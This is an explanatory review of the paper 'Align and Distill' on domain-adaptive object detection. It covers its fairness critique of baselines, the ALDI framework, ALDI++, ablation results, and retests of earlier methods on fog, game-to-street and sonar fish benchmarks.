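# "Align and Distill": Kay, Beery and colleagues on how well object detectors adapt to new conditions

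## Object detectors in new conditions, and what the paper set out to test

Domain-adaptive object detection (DAOD) is the problem of getting a detector trained on labelled images to work in conditions those images do not show, such as fog, another city or another river. Labelling new images is slow and expensive, but collecting them is cheap, so DAOD methods try to improve the detector in the new conditions using the old labelled images and new unlabelled ones. In *Align and Distill*, Kay, Haucke and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers had overstated progress on this problem, mainly because they compared their adapted detectors with baselines that were weaker than they should have been.

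### What a detector outputs, and how AP50 scores it

An object detector takes an image and returns a list of rectangular boxes, each with a class label ("car", "fish") and a confidence score. An evaluator grades the list against boxes that people have drawn on the same image. The usual measure of agreement between two boxes is intersection over union, which is the area they share divided by the total area they cover together. Under AP50, a predicted box counts as correct if that ratio is at least 0.5, so two boxes of equal size must share at least two thirds of their area. If the detector draws two boxes around one fish, only one counts as correct and the other is a false alarm.

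The rest of the score deals with confidence. A user who keeps only the boxes the detector is very sure of will see few false alarms and miss many objects, and a lower cut-off trades one error for the other. AP50 avoids choosing a cut-off. The evaluator lowers it step by step and computes two numbers each time: precision, the fraction of kept boxes that are correct, and recall, the fraction of true objects that the detector has found. Average precision is the area under the resulting curve,

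$$AP = \int_0^1 p(r)\,dr$$

where $p(r)$ is the precision at recall $r$. With several classes, the evaluator averages over them. Papers in this field usually multiply by 100, so a perfect detector scores 100.

### A fish detector at another river

*Align and Distill* has eight authors, seven of whom had already encountered the problem in practice. Fisheries managers on the Pacific coast count migrating salmon with sonar cameras fixed in rivers, and staff go through the footage by hand. The images are grey and noisy, and it is often hard to tell a fish from the background in a single frame. In *The Caltech Fish Counting Dataset*, Kay, Kulits and colleagues (2022) trained a detector on 15 days of video from one site, the left bank of the Kenai River in Alaska. A second program linked its detections from frame to frame and counted the fish that crossed a line in the middle of the picture.

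The counting error (miscounted crossings as a share of true ones) was under 5% on a held-out day at the same site, which is about as good as a human expert. It was 53% at Kenai Channel, a separate body of water nearby, and 32.3% on the Elwha River in Washington.

The cause was mostly the fish's surroundings. A neural network learns whatever patterns separate fish from everything else in its training images, including patterns that hold only at the training site. At Kenai Channel the background was more complex, and the detector mistook parts of it for fish and missed real fish against it. At the Elwha the camera covered a much longer range, and sediment and other noise caused false detections. The researchers also checked that the errors came from detection rather than the tracking step that followed it. When they gave the tracker hand-drawn boxes instead of the detector's output, the counts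 at most sites were nearly as good as the tracker could produce with its settings tuned to each site.

The researchers then gave the detector two extra versions of each frame, one with the clip's average background subtracted and one showing what had changed since the previous frame. The counting error at Kenai Channel fell by 40.2 percentage points, even though the training set still contained no images from the Channel. General improvements to training and inputs can therefore make a detector much better in new conditions without adapting it to them.

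Van Horn, Stathatos and colleagues (2026) later reported in *CFC26* that models which had done well on the 2022 dataset lost accuracy in deployment, and that the losses grew as the new river differed more from the training river. (The first author here is Madison Van Horn; the co-author of *Align and Distill* is Grant Van Horn.) Their new benchmark covers eleven sites, and two of them show that a drop in accuracy can have different causes. On the Mad River in California, including local labels in training cut the counting error from 80% to 33%. On the Eel River, the error was 80% even with local labels, because the fish there are small and far from the camera, which adaptation cannot fix. These figures come from single training runs, but the contrast is large.

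When the same team re-annotated the Kenai Channel videos from the 2022 dataset, they found 55.1% more fish tracks than the original annotators had marked. AP50 counts a correct detection of an unmarked fish as a false alarm, so missing labels distort the score. This matters for *Align and Distill* because its sonar benchmark uses the 2022 test images from the Channel.

### Source, target and the gap between them

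The source domain is the conditions the labelled training images come from, and the target domain is the conditions the detector will have to work in. In the fish example, the left bank of the Kenai is the source and the Channel is a target. The 2022 experiments tested domain generalization, in which the detector is given no target data before the test. Domain adaptation allows unlabelled target images during training. A fishery can easily supply these because a new camera records them from its first day.

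Two reference models make it possible to judge an adaptation method. The source-only model is a detector trained on source images alone, and adaptation has to beat it to be worth anything. The oracle is a detector trained with target labels, which shows what full supervision would achieve. On the *Align and Distill* project page, the authors describe the two as a lower and an upper bound, and the aim of DAOD as closing the gap between them. The share of the gap closed is

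$$\text{share of gap closed} = \frac{AP50_{\text{adapted}} - AP50_{\text{source-only}}}{AP50_{\text{oracle}} - AP50_{\text{source-only}}}$$

Suppose a source-only model scores 50, an adapted model 60 and an oracle 70. Adaptation has closed half the gap. If more careful training raises the source-only model to 57 and the oracle to 72, the same adapted model has closed only 3 of the 15 points, or 20%. Had the source-only model reached 61, the share would be negative, because the adapted model would have scored worse than the one without adaptation. The measure therefore depends on how well the two reference models are trained, and it becomes unstable when their scores are close together.

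The bounds also hold only by convention. An adapted model can in principle beat an oracle trained purely on target images, because the adapted model learns from labelled source images as well. A result above 100% is therefore possible, but it is a reason to check carefully how the researchers trained the oracle.

The choice of backbone and pre-training also affects all of these numbers. The backbone is the part of a detector that turns an image into features, the internal description from which later layers predict boxes and classes. Common backbones include VGG-16 (2014), ResNet-50 (2015) and, more recently, vision transformers. Pre-training means starting from weights already learned on a large general dataset, such as ImageNet, which contains photographs with class labels, or COCO, which contains everyday scenes with outlined objects. A better backbone or richer pre-training can raise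 accuracy in the target domain before any adaptation, so a fair comparison uses the same backbone and pre-training for the source-only model, the adapted model and the oracle.

### Two families of adaptation method

Feature alignment trains the detector to produce similar features for source and target images. In the most common version, a small second network learns to predict from the features which domain an image came from, while the backbone learns to produce features that make those predictions fail. The hope is that a detector whose features don't distinguish fog from clear air will work equally well in both. This use of "align" is unrelated to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values.

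In self-distillation, the detector supplies its own labels. A teacher copy of the model predicts boxes on unlabelled target images, and a student copy learns to match those predictions on distorted versions of the same images. The teacher's weights are usually an exponential moving average (EMA) of the student's weights over training, which makes the teacher's predictions steadier than the student's.

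Many methods combine the two, and the title *Align and Distill* (ALDI for short) joins their names.

### The two driving benchmarks

Most published comparisons use street scenes. Cityscapes is a collection of about 3,500 finely labelled photographs taken from a car, mainly in German cities. Foggy Cityscapes contains the same photographs with fog simulated at three densities, using the estimated distance of each point in the scene. In the benchmark "Cityscapes to Foggy Cityscapes", the detector has labels for the clear images and must find objects of eight classes in the foggy ones: person, rider, car, truck, bus, train, motorcycle and bicycle. The benchmark is convenient because the boxes for the clear images also serve for the foggy ones. However, it is artificial because the streets, camera and traffic stay the same and only the fog is new. Moving a camera to another river changes the riverbed,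 the range and sometimes the species all at once.

"Sim10k to Cityscapes" tests how well a detector adapts from a video game to real streets, and it tests only the detection of cars. Sim10k holds 10,000 images from *Grand Theft Auto V*, with boxes that the makers could extract automatically, and the target is the ordinary Cityscapes photographs. The practical appeal is that a game can produce unlimited labelled images. The change in appearance is broader than in the fog benchmark and includes texture, lighting, car models and street layout.

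### The paper and its three complaints

*Align and Distill* has eight authors. Justin Kay of MIT is the first author, and Sara Beery of MIT and Grant Van Horn of the University of Massachusetts Amherst advised the work in equal roles. The others are Timm Haucke, Suzanne Stathatos, Siqi Deng, Erik Young and Pietro Perona, whose affiliations include Caltech, Amazon Web Services and the Skagit Fisheries Enhancement Group, a salmon-restoration organisation in Washington State.

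Kay, Beery and colleagues posted "Align and Distill" in March 2024, and *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a peer-reviewed journal, published it in March 2025. TMLR (2025) announced a Featured Certification for the paper in its digest of 16 March 2025. Reviewers recommend a paper for this certification, an action editor nominates it, and at least one editor-in-chief has to approve. TMLR's reviewer guidelines reserve the certification for work of very high quality that a leading conference would probably have chosen for a talk or a spotlight. It does not mean that anyone at the journal reran the experiments.

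"Align and Distill" questions the rapid progress reported in adapting object detectors to new conditions. By the early 2020s, published results appeared to show that adaptation could roughly double the AP50 of a source-only model, and several groups claimed to have beaten the oracle. If these results were right, target labels would be almost unnecessary. A fishery could install a camera at a new river, record for a few days and adapt its detector without annotating the footage.

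Kay, Haucke and colleagues first object to how the reference models are trained. Adaptation methods come bundled with techniques that help any detector and need no target images, such as heavy random distortion of the training images and averaging of weights over time. In earlier papers, the adapted model typically had the full set of these techniques while the source-only model and the oracle did not, so researchers credited adaptation with gains that came from better training. Kay, Haucke and colleagues propose giving the reference models every technique that can run without target data. This rule would cover background subtraction in the fish detector. It would also cover the better training in the worked example above, which alone cut the share of the gap closed from 50% to 20%. The rule also raises the oracle's performance, which bears on claims that adapted models have beaten it.

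Kay, Beery and colleagues also complain that research groups implemented their methods inconsistently. The groups used different software libraries, backbones and image sizes, and some even scored their detectors against different versions of the test labels. If one paper then reports a score three points higher than another's, readers cannot tell whether its method is better or its software is newer. A series of such papers can look like steady progress even if the methods hardly differ. In response, Kay and colleagues rebuilt five earlier methods in one framework, ALDI.

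The remaining complaint is that earlier tests were too narrow. The standard benchmarks show streets, and either the source or the target images are at least partly synthetic. Many groups also kept using old backbones such as VGG-16 to compare their results with earlier ones. They were assuming that a method that performs best on an old network in simulated fog will also perform best on a modern network in a real river, and hardly anyone had checked. To test this, "Align and Distill" adds modern backbones and a sonar dataset, CFC-DAOD.

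Kay, Beery and colleagues also entered their own method, ALDI++, in the comparison, so they are competing under rules they wrote. Other groups can repeat the comparison using the released code and data.

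## How ALDI and ALDI++ work, and which parts matter

ALDI is a single configurable training program built on the open-source detection library Detectron2. In *Align and Distill*, Kay and colleagues reproduced each earlier method by changing ALDI's settings. ALDI++ uses another combination of settings and adds a new way of starting the training and a new loss.

### One training step

The program holds two copies of the detector, a student and a teacher, which start with the same weights. At each training step, it draws a batch of labelled source images and unlabelled target images and computes up to three losses. A loss measures how far the student's output is from what it should be, and training adjusts the student's weights to lower it.

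The supervised loss is the one any detector uses. The program distorts each source image at random, runs the student on it, and compares the predicted boxes with the human-drawn ones:

$$L_{\text{sup}} = \frac{1}{N_s} \sum_{i=1}^{N_s} \ell_{\text{det}}\big(\theta_{\text{stu}}(\tilde{x}_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $N_s$ is the number of source images in the batch, $\tilde{x}_i$ a distorted image, $\theta_{\text{stu}}$ the student, $y_i$ the true boxes and classes, and $\ell_{\text{det}}$ the detector's standard loss for one image.

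Target images have no true boxes, so the teacher's predictions take their place. The teacher receives a weakly altered image, for instance one that the program has flipped or rescaled. The student receives the same image with its colours shifted and patches blanked out. The distillation loss uses some measure $\ell$ of how far the student's predictions $p_j$ are from the teacher's predictions $\hat{p}_j$, and averages it over the $N_t$ target images in the batch:

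$$L_{\text{distill}} = \frac{1}{N_t} \sum_{j=1}^{N_t} \ell\big(p_j,\, \hat{p}_j\big)$$

This is useful because the student's task is harder than the teacher's. If a blank patch covers half a car, the student has to find the car from the other half, while the teacher sees all of it.

This loss changes only the student. The teacher then moves a small distance towards the student's new weights:

$$\theta_{\text{tch}} \leftarrow \alpha\,\theta_{\text{tch}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{stu}}$$

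*Cross-Domain Adaptive Teacher for Object Detection* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2021) sets $\alpha$ to 0.9996, so each step moves the teacher 0.04% of the way toward the student. After a lasting change in the student, the teacher takes about 1,700 steps to close half the gap. After training, the program discards the student and keeps the teacher as the finished detector.

This loop is weakest at the start, because the teacher's first predictions come from a model trained only on source images. If that model regularly mistakes some piece of background for a car, the student learns the mistake and the average carries it back into the teacher. Lavoie, Mahmoud and Waslander (2025), in *Large Self-Supervised Models Bridge the Gap in Domain Adaptive Object Detection*, call the arrangement brittle because nothing guarantees that the first labels are good enough to start an improvement. When Li and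 colleagues adapted a detector from photographs to clip art without an alignment loss, accuracy kept dropping as training went on.

### The alignment loss

The optional third loss, in its usual adversarial form, puts a number on the contest between the backbone and the small network that tries to tell the domains apart, the domain classifier. Let $q_i$ be the probability, according to the classifier, that image $i$ came from the target domain. Over a batch of $N$ images, the loss is

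$$L_{\text{align}} = -\frac{1}{N} \Big[ \sum_{i \in \text{target}} \log q_i \;+ \sum_{i \in \text{source}} \log(1 - q_i) \Big]$$

Each image contributes one term to the loss. For a target image, the term is $-\log q_i$, which is close to zero when the classifier is confident and right, and large when it is confident and wrong. The classifier trains to lower this loss and the backbone trains to raise it. If the features hold no trace of the domain and the batch is evenly split, the classifier can do no better than always answering 0.5, which gives a loss of $\log 2$, or about 0.69. A gradient reversal layer lets both train in a single pass. It leaves the features unchanged going forward and flips the sign of the gradient going back to the backbone.

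Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Domain Adaptive Faster R-CNN for Object Detection in the Wild*, brought this technique to object detection and applied it at two levels. An image-level classifier uses the features at every position in the feature map, which reflect differences in lighting and style, and an instance-level classifier uses the features of each candidate object, which reflect differences in size and appearance. Matching the two domains overall does not guarantee that the features of corresponding objects match. As Lavoie and colleagues point out, background can dominate image-level alignment, so a detector might learn very similar features for foggy and clear roads but different ones for foggy and clear cars.

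### Two earlier methods as settings

SADA, introduced in *Scale-Aware Domain Adaptive Faster R-CNN* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021), is the successor to the 2018 method. It keeps the two levels of adversarial training and makes them take account of object size. SADA has no teacher, so a user reproduces it in ALDI by switching off the teacher and the distillation loss, which leaves the supervised loss and alignment at both levels.

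Adaptive Teacher, the method of Li and colleagues, uses all three losses. It first trains a model on source images alone for 10,000 steps, then copies it into both student and teacher. After that, every box the teacher predicts with a score above 0.8 becomes a pseudo-label. Pseudo-labels train the student's classifications but not its box corrections, because the teacher's score reflects confidence in the class, not the box's position. The method also uses an image-level domain classifier, whose loss has a weight of 0.1, compared with 1.0 for the distillation loss.

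| Setting | SADA | Adaptive Teacher | ALDI++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn-in on source images | None | Fixed length | Strong distortions and EMA |
| Source distortions | Weak | Strong on half the images | Strong on all images |
| Student's target distortions | Weak | Strong | Strong, with extra masking |
| Target share of each batch | 50% | 30% | 50% |
| Targets from the teacher | None | Hard | Soft |
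| Alignment | Image and instance | Image | None |

The table shows six possible reasons why Adaptive Teacher might beat SADA, several of which have little to do with the ideas the two papers proposed. Separating their effects requires changing one setting at a time.

### What ALDI++ changes

The new loss in ALDI++ follows the structure of Faster R-CNN, the two-stage detector used in most of these experiments. The first stage, the region proposal network, starts from anchors, a fixed grid of boxes of various shapes. For each anchor it predicts the probability that the box contains an object of any kind (its "objectness") and a correction to the box's position and size. The second stage takes the backbone features inside each resulting proposal and predicts a class and a further correction to the box. The detector therefore learns classification and box correction at each stage, four tasks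 in all.

ALDI++ differs from Adaptive Teacher in four ways, one of which is the burn-in. *Align and Distill* argues that the quality of early pseudo-labels is limited by how well the starting model copes with unfamiliar images, so the burn-in should build that ability. During burn-in, ALDI++ resizes images at random, shifts their colours and cuts out patches, and it keeps an EMA copy of the weights throughout. The student and teacher both start from that copy.

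The second change is soft distillation at both stages of the detector. The student's and teacher's scores are comparable only if both models score the same boxes. In the first stage they already do, because both start from the same anchors. In the second stage they would normally work on different proposals, so ALDI++ uses the student's proposals for both. It then adds up four losses, one per task, with equal weight. An earlier method, Probabilistic Teacher, also used soft targets, but it depends on a modified detector, while the ALDI++ version works with any two-stage detector.

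In the other two changes, each batch contains equal numbers of source and target images, with strong distortions on both, and the alignment loss is turned off because it made training unstable for little gain in accuracy.

### Hard and soft targets

Suppose the teacher gives a real car in the fog a score of 0.78. Adaptive Teacher and most other methods use hard targets with a threshold of 0.8, so they discard the box. The student then trains as though nothing were there, because Faster R-CNN counts any proposal that overlaps no labelled box as background. If the score had been 0.81, the student would have trained towards "car" with full certainty.

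With soft targets, the student trains towards the teacher's score itself, here 0.78. With the cross-entropy loss used here, the push on the student's raw score equals the target minus the student's current probability. If the student currently gives the car 0.60, the hard target pushes it down by 0.60 when the teacher's score is 0.78 and up by 0.40 when it is 0.81. The soft target pushes it up by 0.18 and 0.21 respectively, so a tiny change in the teacher's score no longer reverses the direction of the push.

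Soft targets can also do harm. If the object is really a road sign, the threshold removes the false detection, while the soft target trains the student to make mostly the same mistake. Whether soft targets help more than they hurt depends on how often the teacher is right when it is only fairly confident, which has to be tested by experiment.

Soft distillation removes the confidence threshold from the classification losses but not from the first-stage box loss, which the program computes only for proposals whose objectness the teacher scores at 0.8 or higher. The project page for *Align and Distill* is therefore only partly right to present soft distillation as a way to eliminate the threshold. If the teacher gave the car an objectness score of 0.78, the student would still learn that something is probably there, but the first stage would get no guidance on where its edges are. The second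 stage is less strict and corrects the box wherever the teacher's top class is anything other than background.

### What each part contributes

Kay and colleagues tested the parts by changing one at a time and measuring AP50 on Foggy Cityscapes. By default, they started from COCO weights and an ordinary burn-in with weak distortions, then trained with an EMA teacher, hard targets, equal batches and no alignment. The gains below can't be added together, because each test holds the other parts fixed.

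| Part | Settings compared | AP50 |
|---|---|---|
| Student's target distortions | Weak only | 52.6 |
| | With colour shifts | 59.0 |
| | With colour shifts and erased patches | 63.1 |
| | With colour shifts and MIC masking | 64.3 |
| Teacher | Fixed after burn-in | 52.9 |
| | Student's current weights | 53.8 |
| | EMA of the student | 63.5 |
| Source images in each batch | None | 59.3 |
| | Half | 64.5 |
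| Targets from the teacher | Hard | 63.7 ± 0.1 |
| | Soft | 64.0 ± 0.4 |

Target distortions and the teacher update have the largest effects. Masked image consistency (MIC), a masking technique from an earlier method of the same name, scores 11.7 points higher than weak distortions, and an EMA teacher scores 10.6 points higher than a fixed one. A source-only model scores 51.9, so distillation with weak distortions or a fixed teacher adds only about a point. A student that sees nearly the same image as the teacher has little to learn from the teacher's answer, and a student with a fixed teacher can only copy a model trained on clear weather. Using the student as its own teacher works hardly better than a fixed teacher, so averaging is essential and updating the teacher is not enough.

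Source images also have to stay in the training data. Their labels are the only ones a person has checked, and removing the images lowers the score by 5.2 points.

The new burn-in adds 4.7 points compared with starting directly from COCO weights, and it cuts training time by a factor of ten, measured by how long the model takes to pass 95% of its final score on the target. Part of the gain may come from burn-in in general, which Adaptive Teacher already had, rather than from the strong distortions and EMA that ALDI++ adds. Separately from the tenfold saving, more efficient data loading makes the released program about five times faster per image than Adaptive Teacher's, but this does not affect accuracy.

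Soft targets, the most original part of ALDI++, have the smallest effect in the table. The averages over three runs differ by 0.3, but scores with soft targets vary by 0.4 from run to run, so the experiment does not establish that soft targets are better. *Mitigating Context Bias in Domain Adaptation for Object Detection using Mask Pooling* (2025) rescored the released ALDI++ model on foggy Cityscapes images and reported 67.6, compared with the published 66.8. That difference of 0.8 is more than twice the apparent benefit of soft targets.

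The accuracy of ALDI++ on this benchmark therefore comes much more from its training recipe and starting weights than from its new loss. "Align and Distill" doesn't report the spread over repeated runs for the distortion and teacher-update scores, so differences of a few tenths of a point are too small to trust, but differences of five or ten points are large enough to believe.

### Does alignment add anything to distillation?

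The remaining test directly compares the two families of method. It starts from a source-only model with strong distortions and EMA, which scores 59.1.

| Alignment | Distillation | AP50 |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 59.1 |
| On | Off | 61.7 |
| Off | On | 63.7 |
| On | On | 63.9 |

Alignment adds 2.6 points by itself but only 0.2 when distillation is also used, which is too little to distinguish from zero. One likely reason is that distillation already aligns the features. Kay and colleagues measured the distance between source and target features by fitting a bell-shaped distribution to each and comparing the two. Distillation without any alignment loss greatly reduced this distance, and on the fog benchmark it reduced it more than adding adversarial alignment did.

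In an independent study, *On the Transferability of Agricultural Weed Detection Under Cross-Field Distribution Shift*, Prabhakar, Tenali and colleagues (2026) used the ALDI code to compare distillation with adversarial alignment for moving weed detectors between crops. Distillation again scored higher, on all five pairs of datasets where both methods produced a result. But every adapted model scored below 10 on four of those pairs, so only the fifth, cotton to soybean, is informative. On that pair, distillation reached 50.3 and alignment 42.8, averaged over five runs each, and both were worse than the source-only model's 57.8. On another pair, with only 108 source images, adversarial training diverged and gave no usable detector. The comparison was slightly uneven, since the researchers capped the size of the weight updates in the distillation runs to keep them stable and did not mention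 doing so for alignment.

The best evidence that alignment matters comes from Li and colleagues, who removed the alignment loss from Adaptive Teacher on three benchmarks. This lowered performance by 2.2 points on Foggy Cityscapes, 4.4 when the target was watercolour paintings and 8.7 when it was clip art. Clip art changes the shape of a car, which fog leaves intact, so alignment seems to matter more when the domains are further apart. If so, Kay and colleagues ran their test on the kind of benchmark where alignment helps least. Their better burn-in might also make up the difference on clip art by giving the teacher a sounder start, but they did not test on clip art or watercolours. Even in Li and colleagues' results, removing the teacher and its pseudo-labels lowered performance more than removing alignment on every benchmark, with losses of 9.7 to 17.7 points.

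The form of alignment also matters. When Kay and colleagues tried their domain classifiers without distillation, the image-level one did best in fog, the instance-level one did best on Sim10k to Cityscapes, and using both did best on the sonar data. Instead of adversarial training, Lavoie and colleagues trained the student's features, on both source and target images, to resemble those of DINOv2, a large vision model trained on a huge collection of unlabelled images. They also used a second DINOv2 model with a detection head as a fixed teacher. With both changes, they improved on earlier methods by 7.6 points on BDD100k, a collection of real street scenes, and by 2.3 on Foggy Cityscapes. Their fixed teacher worked, unlike the one in the ALDI experiment, presumably because it starts out far more accurate on target images than a copy of the student.

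## Earlier methods retested on equal terms

Kay and colleagues retested earlier methods under their fairness rule, which gives the source-only model and the oracle every technique that doesn't need target data. Here those techniques were strong image distortions and weight averaging.

On Foggy Cityscapes, the two techniques raised the source-only model's score by 7.2 points, from 51.9 to 59.1, but the oracle's by only 2.6, to 67.2. The gap between the models therefore shrank from 12.7 points to 8.1. The source-only model's starting score of 51.9 looks realistic. In *Mitigating Context Bias in Domain Adaptation for Object Detection using Mask Pooling*, University of Michigan researchers trained a plain detector with the same backbone and COCO weights on the clear images, and it scored 53.8 in fog.

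### The retest in fog

Kay and colleagues rebuilt five methods in ALDI. Two of them, SADA and Adaptive Teacher (AT), appeared in the previous section. Unbiased Mean Teacher (UMT, 2021) combines an EMA teacher with an image generator that makes source images look like target images and vice versa. Probabilistic Teacher (PT, 2022) uses soft targets. MIC (2023) adds an EMA teacher and masked images to SADA's alignment.

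In the retest, every method used a ResNet-50 backbone with a feature pyramid network (FPN), which combines features at several resolutions so that the detector can find both near and distant objects. All the methods started from COCO weights and trained on 1024-pixel images in batches of 48. The original versions of UMT, PT and AT used VGG-16 and 600-pixel images, while those of SADA and MIC used ResNet-50-FPN and 800-pixel images.

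The table compares the retest scores with those from the earlier literature. Each share shows how much of the gap a method closed, relative to the reference models in the same column.

| Foggy Cityscapes | Published AP50 | Share | Retested AP50 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 23.5 | 0% | 59.1 | 0% |
| UMT | 41.7 | 95% | 61.4 | 28% |
| SADA | 44.0 | 107% | 54.2 | −60% |
| PT | 47.1 | 123% | 59.2 | 1% |
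| MIC | 47.6 | 126% | 61.7 | 32% |
| AT | 50.9 | 143% | 63.3 | 52% |
| ALDI++ | – | – | 66.8 | 95% |
| Oracle | 42.7 | 100% | 67.2 | 100% |

AT's published score is 27.4 points above the source-only model. The oracle is 19.2 points above that model, so AT appeared to close 143% of the gap. In the retest, AT gains 4.2 points out of 8.1, or 52%. Two changes cause this fall, and their effects can be roughly separated using the figures above. If the reference models had the modern backbone and pre-training but not the distortions and EMA, the source-only model would score 51.9 and the oracle 64.6, and AT would close 90% of the gap. The modern settings therefore lower AT's result from 143% to 90%, and the fairness rule, which gives the reference models the distortions and EMA as well, lowers it from 90% to 52%. Against reference models without the distortions and EMA, ALDI++ would have closed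 117% of the gap and appeared to beat the oracle.

The old source-only score of 23.5 was very low even for an old backbone. In *Semantically Compatible Knowledge Distillation for Cross-Domain Object Detection with Vision Foundation Models*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) trained a source-only detector with VGG-16 and 560-pixel images. It scored 40.1, almost as high as the old oracle's score. The two set-ups may differ in other details, but a gap of 16.6 points on the same type of backbone supports the complaint that the baselines were weak.

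The retest puts some methods at a greater disadvantage than the fairness rule requires. SADA uses neither strong distortions nor an EMA, but it is compared with a source-only model that uses both. Its negative share therefore reflects the missing techniques as well as its alignment, and doesn't show that the alignment does harm. The plainer source-only model, at 51.9, is the closer match, and SADA scores 2.3 points higher. The negative share is still the relevant number for someone choosing a detector, because better training without adaptation gives a better result than SADA.

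Kay and colleagues may also have underestimated some earlier methods. With ImageNet weights instead of COCO weights, their version of SADA scored 42.9 in fog, slightly below the published 44.0, even though it used larger images. They left UMT's image generator at its default settings and acknowledge that tuning it might have helped. ALDI++ had an advantage because they developed it within the framework and used this benchmark to test it.

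The Michigan researchers' measurements also suggest that much of ALDI++'s lead has little to do with fog. They ran the released model, adapted to fog, on Cityscapes images with simulated rain. It scored 69.8 and their plain detector scored 56.6, a lead of 13.2 points, compared with 13.9 in fog. The plain detector was trained without ALDI++'s heavy image distortions, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of adaptation, but a model that had learned mainly about fog should have lost more of its lead in the rain. On real photographs from KITTI, another driving dataset, the lead was only 3.3 points.

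### Adaptive Teacher and MIC

AT's published score was 3.3 points higher than MIC's, but the comparison was unsound. MIC's developers used a library called maskrcnn-benchmark, while AT's used an early version of Detectron2. They also scored their detectors against different versions of the Cityscapes labels. The same predicted boxes can get a different AP50 when the labels differ, so part of the 3.3-point gap may have come from the difference in labels. AT, though, used an older backbone and smaller images than MIC.

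*Align and Distill* compares AT and MIC in one library, with one set of labels. With a ResNet-50, AT still leads in fog, by 1.6 points when the detector starts from COCO weights and by 7.0 when it starts from ImageNet weights. With a vision transformer, MIC leads by 4.0 points, 70.6 to 66.6. MIC also leads on Sim10k to Cityscapes with either set of starting weights. Neither method is better in general, and a user with a modern backbone could not have chosen between them from the published ranking.

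The order of the other methods changes as well. The published scores of the five methods rise down the table, from 41.7 for UMT to 50.9 for AT. In the retest, UMT, one of the two oldest, beats both SADA and PT. Kay and colleagues say that the differences between methods are smaller on equal terms, but the gap between the worst and best barely shrinks unless SADA is left out. It is 9.2 points in the published scores and 9.1 in the retest, or 4.1 in the retest without SADA.

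### From a video game to real streets

The results on Sim10k to Cityscapes are worse for adaptation, and they depend heavily on pre-training.

| Sim10k to Cityscapes | ImageNet weights | COCO weights |
|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 61.4 | 76.8 |
| UMT | 41.8 | 58.7 |
| SADA | 55.7 | 71.8 |
| PT | 64.3 | 70.6 |
| MIC | 64.3 | 73.1 |
| AT | 56.7 | 72.0 |
| ALDI++ | 69.1 | 78.2 |
| Oracle | 83.3 | 86.1 |

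With COCO weights, all five earlier methods score below a source-only model, which was trained without images of the target streets. MIC comes closest, at 3.7 points below. ALDI++ scores 1.4 points above the source-only model, or 1.0 above according to the third version of the paper, which gives ALDI++ a score of 77.8. These leads close 15% and 11% of the gap, respectively.

According to the abstract of *Align and Distill*, ALDI++ beats the previous best method on this benchmark by 5.7 points, but the table does not support that number. ALDI++ leads MIC by 5.1 points with its earlier score, 4.7 with its later one, and 4.8 with ImageNet weights. The discrepancy is small, but Kay, Beery and colleagues should have caught it in a paper about careful comparison.

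The abstract also says that ALDI++ is the only method to outperform a fair baseline here, but this is true only with COCO weights. With ImageNet weights, PT and MIC both beat the source-only model by 2.9 points, and ALDI++ beats it by 7.7. Even so, earlier papers made the progress look much larger. PT's published score of 55.1 closes 63% of the gap between the published references of 35.5 and 66.4, compared with 13% in the retest.

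The difference probably arises because COCO contains many labelled photographs of real cars, so a detector that starts from COCO weights has already learned to find the target objects. Switching from ImageNet to COCO weights raises the source-only score by 15.4 points, twice the largest gain from adaptation in the table. With COCO weights, "source-only" is a slightly misleading name, since the model has learned from real cars as well as simulated ones. Starting from these weights is sensible for street scenes, because COCO is free to use. Where no large labelled dataset contains the target objects, the ImageNet column may be the better guide.

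### Do stronger detectors need adaptation less?

Kay and colleagues suggest that adaptation brings diminishing returns as detectors improve. Their main paper tests this with ViT-B, a medium-sized vision transformer, and the third version adds four more detectors. Two of them use larger backbones, ViT-L and ConvNeXt-L, in the same kind of two-stage detector. The other two are YOLO, which predicts all its boxes in a single pass, and Deformable DETR, which uses a transformer to predict a set of boxes directly. Kay and colleagues adapt these two with versions of ALDI rewritten for each detector.

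| Detector | Source-only | Adapted | Oracle | Gain | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Foggy Cityscapes** | | | | | |
| Deformable DETR | 44.5 | 44.8 | 50.0 | 0.3 | 5% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet weights | 51.9 | 63.9 | 62.4 | 12.0 | 114% |
| YOLOv5m | 58.8 | 62.5 | 66.3 | 3.7 | 49% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 58.9 | 63.3 | 64.1 | 4.4 | 85% |
| ResNet-50, COCO weights | 59.1 | 66.8 | 67.2 | 7.7 | 95% |
| ViT-B | 68.1 | 71.0 | 74.5 | 2.9 | 45% |
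| ViT-L | 70.2 | 76.1 | 77.4 | 5.9 | 82% |
| **Sim10k to Cityscapes** | | | | | |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet weights | 61.4 | 69.1 | 83.3 | 7.7 | 35% |
| YOLOv5m | 75.0 | 75.0 | 88.0 | 0.0 | 0% |
| ResNet-50, COCO weights | 76.8 | 77.8 | 86.1 | 1.0 | 11% |
| ViT-B | 81.7 | 81.8 | 89.8 | 0.1 | 1% |

The Sim10k to Cityscapes results fit the claim. Adaptation adds 7.7 points to the weakest source-only model and a point or less to the three stronger ones. Each adapted model still scores at least 8 points below its oracle, so the small gains are not due to a lack of room for improvement.

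The pattern does not hold in fog, where a strong baseline is a poor predictor of a small gain across detectors. If it held, ViT-L would gain less than ViT-B, but it gains twice as much. Deformable DETR has the weakest source-only model and gains almost nothing. Better pre-training does reduce the gain for ResNet-50, from 12.0 points to 7.7. I would not read much into the exact order of the detectors, because each has only one score and there is no measure of run-to-run variation.

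The choice of detector matters more than the choice of adaptation method. A ViT-B trained only on clear-weather images scores 68.1 in fog, higher than ALDI++ with a ResNet-50. If the available hardware can run the larger network, it makes sense to switch to it before considering adaptation. A small device in a car or a river may not be able to run it.

The fairness problem extends beyond Faster R-CNN. Three earlier methods for transformer detectors scored between 41.3 and 44.3 in fog, all below a properly trained source-only Deformable DETR. An earlier method for YOLO scored 55.9, while a smaller YOLO model reaches 58.8 without adaptation.

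### When the adapted model beats the oracle

In the table, ALDI++ beats the oracle in fog by 63.9 to 62.4 when both use ImageNet weights, even though the oracle has the distortions and the EMA. This looks like the kind of result that Kay and colleagues set out to correct. One possible cause is noisy labels. Kay and colleagues note that a program generated the benchmark's boxes from outlines of objects, and that some of the boxes are wrong.

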